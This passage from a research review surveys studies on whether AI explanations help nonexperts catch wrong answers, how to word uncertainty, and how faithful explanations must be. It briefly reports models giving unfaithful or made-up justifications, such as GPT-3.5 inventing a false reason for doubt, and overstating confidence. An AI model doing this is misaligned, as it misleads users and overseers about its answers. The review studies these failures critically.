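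"False trust" is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For one-sided explanations, it is 58.0 / (74.0 + 58.0) = 43.9%, since there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The group that saw no explanation had the highest false trust. Palod and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge couldn't tell right from wrong when they saw only an answer. But if so, the explanations must have helped the other groups tell right answers from wrong ones.

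The two measures can also move in opposite directions. A one-sided explanation lowered false trust because people accepted more right answers, even though they also accepted slightly more wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers matters more to a patient whose diagnosis is wrong. For that patient, giving arguments for and against looks best, because it reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9%.

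That reduction could easily be due to chance. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so random variation could often produce a difference of 10 points or more between two groups. Showing readers both sides is still promising. A nonexpert who reads only the case for an answer has to think of the objections alone, which is difficult in an unfamiliar subject. The ChatGPT explanations that worked so well on the law questions also gave readers information about the alternative answers. However, people accepted fewer right answers after reading both sides than after reading a one-sided explanation (67.7% versus 74.0%), and a model that must argue against a right answer may have to invent a flaw.

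Explanations also seem to have helped when people said they had no idea how to solve a problem. They judged 46.7% of the answers correctly with no explanation, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 58.9% with a full trace. Random guessing would get 50%, so even with a full trace they did only 8.9 percentage points better than chance.

### What can the reader check?

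These results may be mixed because explanations help when readers can check the steps against something in front of them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites two earlier papers that suggest this. Fok and Weld argued that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people verify answers only when it takes little enough effort.

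The law questions fit this hypothesis. The argument and all four options were on the screen, so participants could see if the explanation misdescribed one of them. The predictions about students and incomes fit too. Participants could check from the table that a student had never failed a class, but not whether this outweighed how little the student studied. A loan applicant is in a similar position. She knows how long her credit history is but not how much it should count.

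The results on visual puzzles are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Written explanations didn't improve accuracy, even though people could see the whole puzzle and a claim that each row adds one triangle is easy to check. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to translate sentences into spatial relationships. The explanations may also have been poor. Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers gave it the numbers.

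Kim and colleagues provide a closer test, because some of their explanations contained a mistake that readers could detect without outside knowledge. One explanation said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in a similar way. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

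Contradictions therefore seem to help people notice errors, but the researchers didn't insert them at random, so those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. More strikingly, people still accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time. They had all the information they needed to reject it, but most apparently didn't do the sum or didn't act on the result.

When there was no explanation, adding links to sources improved error recovery from 21.8% to 31.8%, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of this difference may reflect the kind of person who checks sources. Several participants also said that an answer with sources seemed more credible, so the links worked partly as a signal of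 quality.

Adding an explanation to the sources reduced error recovery to 23.1%, almost as low as with neither. Perhaps a good-looking explanation made the links seem unnecessary. People opened them slightly less often when there was an explanation, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and generally accurate, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their claims. Such links could increase trust without helping anyone catch the error.

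The format of an explanation may affect how easily people can find a mistake in it. Lim and colleagues showed 50 people at an American university GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, with one error inserted into some of the solutions. Participants flagged 92% to 96% of the flawed solutions, depending on the format, but differed more in how well they located the error. When they picked out a step in a flawed solution, they chose the right one in 21 of 22 ordinary step-by-step solutions, compared with 12 of 21 solutions that set out a plan before carrying it out.

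The researchers also warn about false alarms, in which people see errors in correct solutions. This happened with 2 of 26 ordinary solutions and 5 of 26 that began with a plan, a difference too small to mean much.

These high detection rates do not show that people are good at catching AI errors, because the questionnaire asked participants to look for a faulty step. Each participant also saw the same problem solved in six formats, some with an error and some without, and could compare the solutions. A person who asks a chatbot a question usually sees one solution and has no particular reason to suspect it.

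So it probably helps readers to have something visible to check against, but they also need a reason to check. Comparing several solutions or reading comments on the answers the AI rejected can give them one. None of these experiments isolates the effect of having something to check against. A direct test would give two groups the same law questions and explanations, but let only one group see the original argument while judging the answer.

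### Is it enough to ask readers?

Experiments like these are slow and expensive, because people have to make decisions and researchers have to know the right answers. In his evaluation challenge, Reiter looks for a cheaper method. Researchers in his field most often show people texts and ask them to rate and comment on them. He asks whether these ratings can give reliable estimates of trust and scrutability, and whether researchers first need to check that the explanations are accurate.

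People sometimes give the highest ratings to the format that best helps them judge answers. Students gave ChatGPT's explanations of the law questions the highest scores for understanding, clarity and trust, and were also most accurate with them. In the study by Lim and colleagues, people rated ordinary step-by-step solutions as the easiest to understand and the ones they would rely on most, and were also best at finding errors in them. The researchers stress that, overall, people preferred solutions that began with a plan, but only 13 of the 50 chose that format, compared with 11 who chose ordinary solutions.

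In other cases, the ratings were misleading. Students answering the law questions trusted the AI's probabilities slightly more than the expert's explanations (4.00 versus 3.80 out of 5), but got fewer answers right with the probabilities (47.0% versus 55.5%).

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But the one-sided explanations were written afterwards by a different model that had played no part in producing the answers. The traces came from the model that gave the answers, though they may not accurately record how it reached them.

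People also seem to have treated a helpful trace as evidence that the answer was right. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. A trace that reads well is weak evidence that the answer is right, though one that makes no sense to the reader may be a useful warning.

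Kim and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that ratings can reveal that people like explanations but not whether the explanations help them spot errors. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Theta's response offered a good justification for its answer. When a response had an explanation but no sources, the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. When it also had sources, the averages were 5.99 and 5.44, so people rated the justifications for wrong answers somewhat lower.

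Researchers can easily improve rating studies by including explanations of some wrong answers and reporting the ratings for those separately. If people rate them as highly as explanations of right answers, the explanations probably aren't making errors easier to see. Lower ratings would be encouraging but wouldn't be enough to show that explanations help people reject wrong answers, because people may notice a weakness and still accept the answer.

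These ratings concern explanations that argue for a wrong answer. An explanation can also be wrong about how the system reached its answer, and readers seem no better at noticing that. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw responses one at a time found them equally trustworthy whether the explanations were genuine or unfaithful. So the answer to Reiter's second question is probably yes. Researchers need to check accuracy themselves before they ask readers for ratings, because a high rating doesn't show that an explanation is accurate.

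A different way to save money is to replace the readers with language models. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five earlier studies of explanations and had 14 models take the place of the human participants. They then compared how people and models ranked the different types of explanation, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* types of explanation with no ties,

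*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The average correlation between the models' rankings and the human rankings was 0.65 across all models and studies. It was 0.67 for the study of reliance, but that study had only three conditions to rank: no AI advice, advice with the important inputs highlighted, and advice with similar examples. With three conditions, a model that swaps two neighbouring ones still scores 0.5. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5, and only four reproduced the human ranking perfectly. Three of the six possible rankings score 0.5 or more, so a random guess would do that well half the time. All 14 models scored above zero, which is some evidence of real agreement, though models with similar training may share the same errors.

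Kenny and colleagues suggest using language models to compare early designs, then testing the most promising ones on people. The human tests matter because a model that can already work out the answer is a poor substitute for a nonexpert who can't. On another of their reliance tasks, which involved classifying text, the models were so accurate without help that explanations had little room to improve their performance, and the researchers left that task out of their main analysis.

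## How should an explanation say how sure the system is and where its data are weak?

Readers might catch more wrong answers if explanations showed when to doubt the AI. When Cohen and colleagues gave students visual puzzles, those who saw the AI's probabilities corrected more of its mistakes than those who read its explanations, though the difference could have been due to chance. But written explanations usually express doubt in words rather than probabilities.

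Reiter thinks explanations should use vague terms where possible, because people naturally think in qualitative terms. He poses his vague-language challenge because readers may misunderstand those terms. A nonexpert can read "minor amounts" of water in the Statoil report as easily as an engineer can, but may not know how much water that is.

### What readers understand by "rare" and "likely"

European guidelines for medicine leaflets define a "common" side effect as one that affects 1% to 10% of patients, and a "rare" one as one that affects 0.01% to 0.1%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands such words and which formats people prefer. On average, people took "common" to mean about 59% and "rare" to mean about 10%. Individual answers ranged from 10% to 100%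 for "common" and from 0% to 80% for "rare", so one person may take "rare" to mean a higher risk than another person takes "common" to mean.

People misjudge a probability less when they read it as a number instead of a word. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment in which 120 patients taking statins estimated the chance of a side effect. They put it at 34.2% when they read that the side effect was "common", and at 8.1% when they read the equivalent number.

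The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also has an official scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "unlikely" means less than 33%. In a study by Budescu and colleagues, people who read sentences from IPCC reports took "likely" to mean 54% on average and "unlikely" to mean 44%. That is a gap of 10 points instead of the intended minimum of 33.

Official scales also differ. A 6% risk is "common" on a European medicine leaflet but "very unlikely" in a climate report. Both labels are correct on their own scales, but a reader who doesn't know which scale applies could get opposite impressions of the same risk.

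Printing a numerical range next to a probability word can help readers understand it as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, people's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. The overlap rose to 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets. It was only 39% when people had to click a link to see the official table, and about half of them never clicked.

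Adding a number doesn't always correct the impression given by a misleading word. *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?* surveyed 1,003 adults in England, using the recommended descriptions that combine a word with a number. It found that 45% thought a "common" side effect was likely or very likely to happen to them. If most readers understand a word differently from the people who chose it, it is probably better to drop the word.

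A writer who calls an outcome "unlikely" may also suggest, without meaning to, that the evidence is weak. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought that scientists agreed less about an outcome when its description was negative, such as "unlikely", than when it was positive, such as "a small probability".

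### Three ways to state one risk

The online calculator gave Reiter's smoker, John, a 6% risk of lung cancer. An explanation could tell him this in three ways:

- "You are unlikely to develop lung cancer in the next six years."
- "You have a 6% chance of developing lung cancer in the next six years."
- "Out of 100 people like you, about 6 will develop lung cancer in the next six years."

The first is the easiest to read and the least informative. In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, people took "unlikely" to mean about 18% on average, which is three times John's risk. Individual answers went as high as 85%.

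The third is a natural frequency, which counts people instead of giving a percentage. *Beyond Fracture Probability* says that people consistently find natural frequencies easier to understand. The most dramatic evidence, though, comes from harder tasks in which people, unlike John, have to work out the answer themselves. In *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, students who had to work out one probability from several others got 42% of the answers right with natural frequencies but only 5% with probabilities.

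For a single risk like his, *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends a simple frequency or percentage, as long as the sentence states the group and the time period. "6% of people like you" identifies the group, which "a 6% chance" leaves out. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, however, 7 of 14 people interviewed found frequencies hard to understand. One said that "190 out of 1000" was hard to imagine, though 6 out of 100 is presumably easier.

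In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, people who were better with numbers gave ranges closer to the official ones, although the correlation was only 0.25. For people with very low numeracy, *Beyond Fracture Probability* recommends adding a picture of 100 figures with some highlighted. Even among people who received a number, only 9% to 50% gave the correct probability afterwards, according to *Words or numbers?*, a review of experiments on side effects. Patients still seem to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues examined, most people preferred numbers, alone or together with words.

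### How sure does a chatbot sound?

John's calculator produces a probability, so the explanation only has to put it into words. Chatbot users usually have to guess from the text how likely an answer is to be right.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people judge a model's confidence from its explanations. They gave American adults multiple-choice or trivia questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and compared it with the participants' estimates.

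One measure was how often a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right more often than they were. The explanations conveyed very little of the useful information the models had about their own reliability.

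In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People responded sensibly to these phrases. They also trusted longer explanations more, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

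Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They did this by keeping only the ratings from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match, so no participant used a chatbot designed to work this way. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy.

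Participants' own answers didn't improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to find a better answer. The warning may be more useful outside an experiment, because a patient who learns that a chatbot is unsure can ask a doctor.

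Telling a model to sound unsure can also make its explanation worse. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. But in the "not sure" version of its explanation, it wrote that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", which is wrong because they are stuck together. The model apparently made up a reason for the doubt it was told to express.

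Models and people may also mean different things by the same word. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions, such as "possible", into numbers. The models put them in the same order as people do, but gave "possible" about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted such words in models' answers into numbers, using averages from studies of people, and checked whether the surer answers were right more often. The words distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, GPT-4o's answers to school maths problems, they did worse than chance, so a reader who took the words at face value would have trusted the wrong answers more.

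### Can models put an accurate number on their confidence?

A developer could avoid the ambiguity by asking the model for a percentage. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 questions with four options each. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score:

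Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Someone who guesses every time and states 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse.

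That comparison is a little unfair, because the Brier score also depends on how much a model knows. A model that is right half the time and always says it is 50% sure states its confidence accurately, yet it scores 0.25. But a lack of knowledge alone can't explain Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367, because it could have scored 0.25, which is better, by saying "50%" every time.

Models can be far too confident about very hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that were suitable for the test, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. Its estimates were somewhat informative, since it solved 23.5% of the problems it rated at 75% or higher and 7.1% of the rest.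 Part of the overconfidence probably comes from the selection, because a model that picks the problems it rates highest will pick many that it has overrated. Predicting whether future research will succeed is also different from judging an answer the model has already given.

Small models are worse at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' activations contain a good signal of whether an answer is right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to this signal. When the researchers altered the activations to make the stated confidence follow the signal, the stated confidence became considerably more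 accurate. For now, developers may get a more accurate estimate by measuring a model's confidence than by asking the model to state it.

### What a probability leaves out

Even a well-calibrated probability, one that is right on average, can mislead a particular reader. Reiter illustrates his data-quality challenge with two cases. In one, developers train a lung cancer model only on Americans, few of whom grew up malnourished or in extremely polluted air. Someone uses it to estimate the risk of a woman in Delhi who has been malnourished for most of her life. In the other, a man doesn't know whether lung cancer runs in his family, perhaps because he is adopted. Many systems would still give both people a risk estimate.

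Suppose a calculator gives a smoker a 5% risk if he has no family history of lung cancer and a 10% risk if he has one, and that one in five such smokers has one. If the adopted man leaves the question blank, the calculator might use the average:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%

This is a sensible estimate, but John also got 6%, from a calculation that included his family history, so he has nothing more to look up on that point. The adopted man could find that his risk is 10% by tracing one relative, but he can't tell that from the 6% figure.

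If the calculator doesn't ask about pollution or diet, it gives the woman in Delhi the same risk as an American who gave the same answers. Its developers could check thousands of Americans with a predicted risk of 6%, find that exactly 6% of them developed cancer, and still not know whether the prediction is accurate for her. A natural frequency could mislead her further, because "6 in 100 people like you" implies that the calculator has data on people like her.

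Data can also be thin for one group within the right population. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2024) presents a simple program that predicts heart disease from 2,279 health records. Its predictions are right 92% of the time overall. It rates two groups of patients as low risk, but it has 1,519 records for one group and only 19 for the other. Even if none of the 19 people had developed heart disease, the true risk for patients like them could plausibly be as high as 15%. With no cases in 1,519 records, the highest plausible risk would be about 0.2%.

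### What patients want to know about the data

Comments on the online IVF tool show that these gaps trouble users. Sivaprasad and colleagues found that, apart from display problems, the most common theme was why the tool left out something that users considered important. One woman with severe endometriosis assumed that her chances must be lower than the tool's estimate. The developers had data on endometriosis but left it out because it didn't significantly predict a birth, and the tool doesn't include this explanation. Another woman was using IVF because she was in a lesbian relationship, so the tool's question about how long she had been trying to conceive made no sense for her.

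Patients may not ask about the data on their own. Only one participant in the follow-up study brought up the model's accuracy unprompted, but 8 of 11 chose questions about its performance or data when shown a list.

Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest separating four situations: the developers tested a factor and it made no difference, earlier research had ruled it out, the data include too few people like the patient, or the model has no information about the factor. The first two can reassure a patient, but the last two should make her more careful. A general warning that "this tool does not consider everything" would therefore be of little use to her. NIST, the US standards agency, also includes "knowledge limits" among its principles for explainable AI.

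There seems to be little evidence on whether such statements change anyone's decisions. Sivaprasad and colleagues showed that patients want them and proposed a chatbot to provide them, but didn't test whether they affect what patients do. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot helped people recognise which questions an explanation couldn't answer, but the study tested comprehension rather than decisions. A warning about data could also do harm if it made people ignore a prediction that was good enough for them.

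For the adopted man, using the invented figures above, an explanation might read:

> Out of 100 Americans who gave the same answers as you, about 6 would develop lung cancer in the next six years, and about 94 would not. You said you don't know whether lung cancer runs in your family. Your risk is about 5 in 100 if it doesn't and about 10 in 100 if it does. We built this calculator using information about people in the United States. If you grew up somewhere with very polluted air, or often without enough to eat, the result may be wrong for you, and we can't tell you by how much. We recommend talking to a doctor before you rely on it.

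The second paragraph gives both possible figures because the calculator can work them out, and he can use them to decide whether it is worth tracing a relative. The third gives no figure because nobody has the data to calculate one. He can't inspect the model, but he can check whether the third paragraph applies to him, because he knows where he grew up and whether he had enough to eat. If the calculator included a question about this, it could show the last paragraph only to the people it concerns.

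## Can one explanation meet all three demands, and must it?

One explanation can meet all three demands if the program is small enough. The bank's lending program adds up four numbers and compares the total with a cutoff, so a clear letter could describe the whole process with a sentence about each number. This is harder for larger systems. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, argue that a good explanation is both easy to understand and faithful, and that these criteria "almost always conflict". A full trace of how a neural network with millions of nodes made a prediction would be too complex to follow, and in their view any simplification makes it less faithful.

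They are right about the full trace. But a writer can simplify an explanation either by leaving things out or by writing something that isn't quite true. A letter that mentions only one of the factors behind a refusal is incomplete but may be entirely true.

### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguish soundness from completeness. An explanation is sound to the extent that what it says about the system is true, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system.

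The researchers tested soundness and completeness with a program that recommended songs. It found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose among the artists' songs. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommendations and read explanations on paper. To make an explanation less sound, the researchers described a simpler program that imitated the real one. The least sound version gave a single feature, such as danceability, and marked the other six "Not used for this prediction". To make an explanation less complete, they left out the program's confidence, an overview of how it worked and some of the similar listeners.

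The researchers scored people's understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements they made about the program from the number of correct ones. Those who received the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores and trusted the explanations most. People who received complete but unsound explanations came second on average, but they included the three who trusted the explanations least, one of whom couldn't understand why the explanations kept going back to loudness. People did badly with explanations that were sound but incomplete, or middling on both counts. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness.

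Groups of four or five people are weak evidence for that conclusion. Some of the advantage also came from the study's design, because only the two groups with complete explanations received the overview, and the scoring gave credit for describing its contents. Completeness has drawbacks too. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that Narayanan and colleagues found in an experiment with 100 people that larger explanations slowed readers down and left them less satisfied.

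The music listeners also grew suspicious because they saw the same odd reason several times, whereas a loan applicant gets a single letter.

### What may the bank leave out?

Suppose the bank writes, "We refused your loan because of a missed payment." She did miss a payment, but most people would take the letter to mean that she would otherwise have got the loan. Without the missed payment, she would still have scored only 34, below the cutoff of 40. A letter that mentions only her short credit history also leaves out a factor, but a longer history would have raised her score to 42, enough for the loan.

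This suggests that an omission is acceptable if the reader's predictions and actions stay correct for the purpose at hand. If she wants a loan, the letter about credit history passes this test and the letter about the missed payment fails. The second letter may also be inaccurate. Weld and Bansal draw on a philosophical tradition that defines a cause as something without which the event would not have happened. By that definition, "because of a missed payment" is false, while "a missed payment counted against you" is true.

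The rule is harder to apply when other things change before the reader can act. Suppose the program also takes 3 points off applicants once they turn 25. If the applicant is 24 and waits two years for her credit history to grow, she will score 39, and the bank will refuse her even though she did what the letter implied. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses a similar applicant, who assumes that her explanation will still hold when she is two years older. The bank therefore has to check her predictions both for today and for the date when she is likely to reapply.

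The rule is harder to apply when the reader has a purpose she doesn't yet know about. Suppose her income earned her 9 points instead of 6, but the program took off 3 for her postcode. Her total is still 20, and a longer credit history would still bring it to 42. Leaving out the postcode doesn't affect her plans to get a loan, so the rule seems to allow it. But if she knew about the postcode, she might want to complain. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that a minimal explanation can be a lie by omission if it relies on the reader's false beliefs, and she probably believes that her postcode doesn't count. The rule works only if "the purpose at hand" includes purposes she would have if she knew the facts, so the bank can't decide for her that she cares only about reapplying.

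The rule also can't replace the demand for truth, because a false letter can still lead her to the right action. Correct predictions don't show that a reader has understood, either. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), only about half of the people who correctly predicted at least 80% of an AI's decisions could name the AI's rule. So the rule works best as a limit on what a writer may leave out of an explanation that is otherwise true.

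### When nobody can list the causes

Whether an omission misleads depends partly on what the reader already believes. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start their definition of a good explanation from counterfactuals, but argue that an explainer must also consider how strongly the other person already believes each fact the explanation could include. If the bank's program refuses two applicants because their credit histories are short, one may know that her history is short but not that lenders care, while the other may know that lenders care but not that the bank's record of her is so short. Each applicant's explanation should include the fact she doesn't know.

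Mahon and colleagues also argue that good explanations of language models' outputs are hard to produce. A definition like theirs would be demanding because nobody has a list of everything that could affect a chatbot's reply, whereas the bank can list every input to its program and recalculate the score without any one of them. The facts that matter to the reply may also be ones that no reader would think of. In one example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model misstated the range of a function in computer code, and renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it made the mistake.

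That paper tests explanations by editing the prompt and measuring how much the rate of the model's behaviour changes. It counts a claimed cause as real if the rate changes by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changes by at most 15. The researchers don't treat the written explanations as correct, because many are compelling but probably miss important causes.

It is also less clear what needs explaining in a reply of several paragraphs. A loan decision is yes or no, but a reader of medical advice might ask why the model recommended one drug, why it didn't mention another, or why it sounded so worried. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) have started testing explanations of longer texts in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Models' explanations helped people predict how the models would summarise other news stories, but helped less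 with predicting their medical suggestions.

Some direct evidence also suggests that accuracy and ease of understanding can conflict. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. One way of prompting them produced smaller edits that were closer to the evidence people would point to, but less faithful to what changed the models' decisions. However, larger models' edits were both more faithful and closer to people's own reasons, so the two goals don't always conflict.

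### Should the model be simpler?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) would avoid the problem by changing the model. A black box is a model whose workings people can't follow. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposes that nobody should use one for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without first proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

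A model of pneumonia patients shows the appeal of models that people can inspect directly. Caruana and colleagues trained it to predict each patient's risk of death by adding up separate contributions from features such as age, and from some pairs of features. Anyone could inspect each contribution on a graph. One graph showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, which no doctor would expect. The likely reason was that patients with asthma had received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model was accurate on the test data, but it could have badly underestimated the danger to a patient with asthma who hadn't received that treatment. Because the researchers could see the mistake, they could correct it by setting asthma's contribution to zero. A short explanation of a black-box model might have left out the effect of asthma.

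Weld and Bansal, who describe this case, report that such models compete well with neural networks when the data has a moderate number of meaningful features. They do much worse on text, images and sound, which have millions of features. Researchers are trying to build language models with readable internal parts, but the ones in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) have only 125 million parameters. Training that pushed too hard for readability produced parts that were perfectly clear but carried no information, so the researchers changed the training to prevent this.

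Rudin's position is therefore much stronger for loans than for chatbots. Even for loans, people would still need a written explanation of a simple model's decision. The pneumonia model, for example, had 56 components, and a patient couldn't be expected to study 56 graphs. But a simple model gives the bank a reliable way to check the written explanation, because the bank can calculate what would happen if any factor were different.

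### Can a false explanation be good enough?

The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that understanding often rests on claims that are "true enough" for the purpose, rather than literally true. She calls some of these claims "felicitous falsehoods". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes them as deliberate inaccuracies that increase understanding by exposing structure that is otherwise hard to see. For example, a physics teacher who ignores air resistance helps students see what gravity does.

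Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation must be true. *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* (2025) recounts that Carl Hempel required the statements in a scientific explanation to be true, while Alisa Bokulich has argued that even fictions can explain. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) applies the more permissive view to AI. A completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as hard to understand as the model, and a simpler one must contain some falsehood. The paper argues that since scientists often learn from simplified models, people can learn from simplified explanations of AI too.

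But physicists know that they are ignoring air resistance, and roughly when it starts to matter. A nonexpert who reads an explanation of a loan decision usually doesn't know which parts are simplified. The falsehood is also often unnecessary. "We refused you mainly because of your short credit history" is true, and as easy to read as a letter claiming that nothing else counted against the applicant. Elgin's argument is more persuasive when no true statement would be as clear, which may be the case with the "even though" in Reiter's story about the smoker.

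Even a completely accurate explanation of a model can give a reader false ideas about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, borrow Elgin's phrase to ask what follows from a "faithful enough" explanation of a "reliable enough" model. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. But even perfect reliability and faithfulness wouldn't show that the model reaches its predictions in the way that the world produces the outcomes, because a model can predict well from correlations that aren't causal.

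Oh and Jin write about scientists, who can run more experiments before they believe an explanation, but a patient can't do that. If she reads that her asthma lowered her predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, the explanation describes the model accurately, but she may conclude that she can safely wait to see a doctor. By the rule about omissions, the explanation fails unless it warns her that asthma doesn't protect people.

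### Is it enough that readers can check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people decide whether to accept an AI's advice only to the extent that they let people verify it. In their main example, an AI system claims that there is a way through a maze and highlights the path. Finding the path might take a long time, but anyone can quickly check that it doesn't cross a wall. How the system found it makes no difference. For a single decision, they write, "faithfulness is not as important as verifiability".

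To support this, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. People with the AI did better in all five cases where the explanation let them verify its answer. They did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published.

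They also admit that most tasks don't allow easy verification. Nobody can verify a six-year cancer risk on the day of the prediction. Even in the maze, a faulty path doesn't prove that there is no way through. If the question is which of three exits is closest, they expect that a path to one exit won't help much, while the shortest paths to all three would. The ChatGPT explanations that the law students did so well with similarly covered every possible answer.

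*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) objects that information can improve decisions without verifying anything. A doctor who learns that a system is often wrong about patients like hers can give more weight to her own examination, even though she still doesn't know whether this diagnosis is right.

The loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused her. An explanation that doesn't describe the process behind the refusal can't tell her that, even if it argues well for the refusal. She isn't deciding whether to accept an answer, and she has no solution to check, such as a path through a maze. Fok and Weld's theory fits a person who asks an AI system for an answer much better than a person about whom the system has made a decision. They limit it to the first case, and accept that faithful explanations are useful for purposes such as debugging and audits.

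### Is no explanation better than a misleading one?

A false explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation. An applicant who believes the false letter about her income may waste a year trying to fix the wrong problem, while an applicant who gets no explanation at least knows that she doesn't know the reason. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds the ethical objection that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right.

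Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would largely give up on explaining black boxes to users after the fact. They would instead have experts test AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the ones that perform well. They argue that explaining a black box is paradoxical, because if an explanation matched the model completely, the model would no longer be a black box, and any other explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

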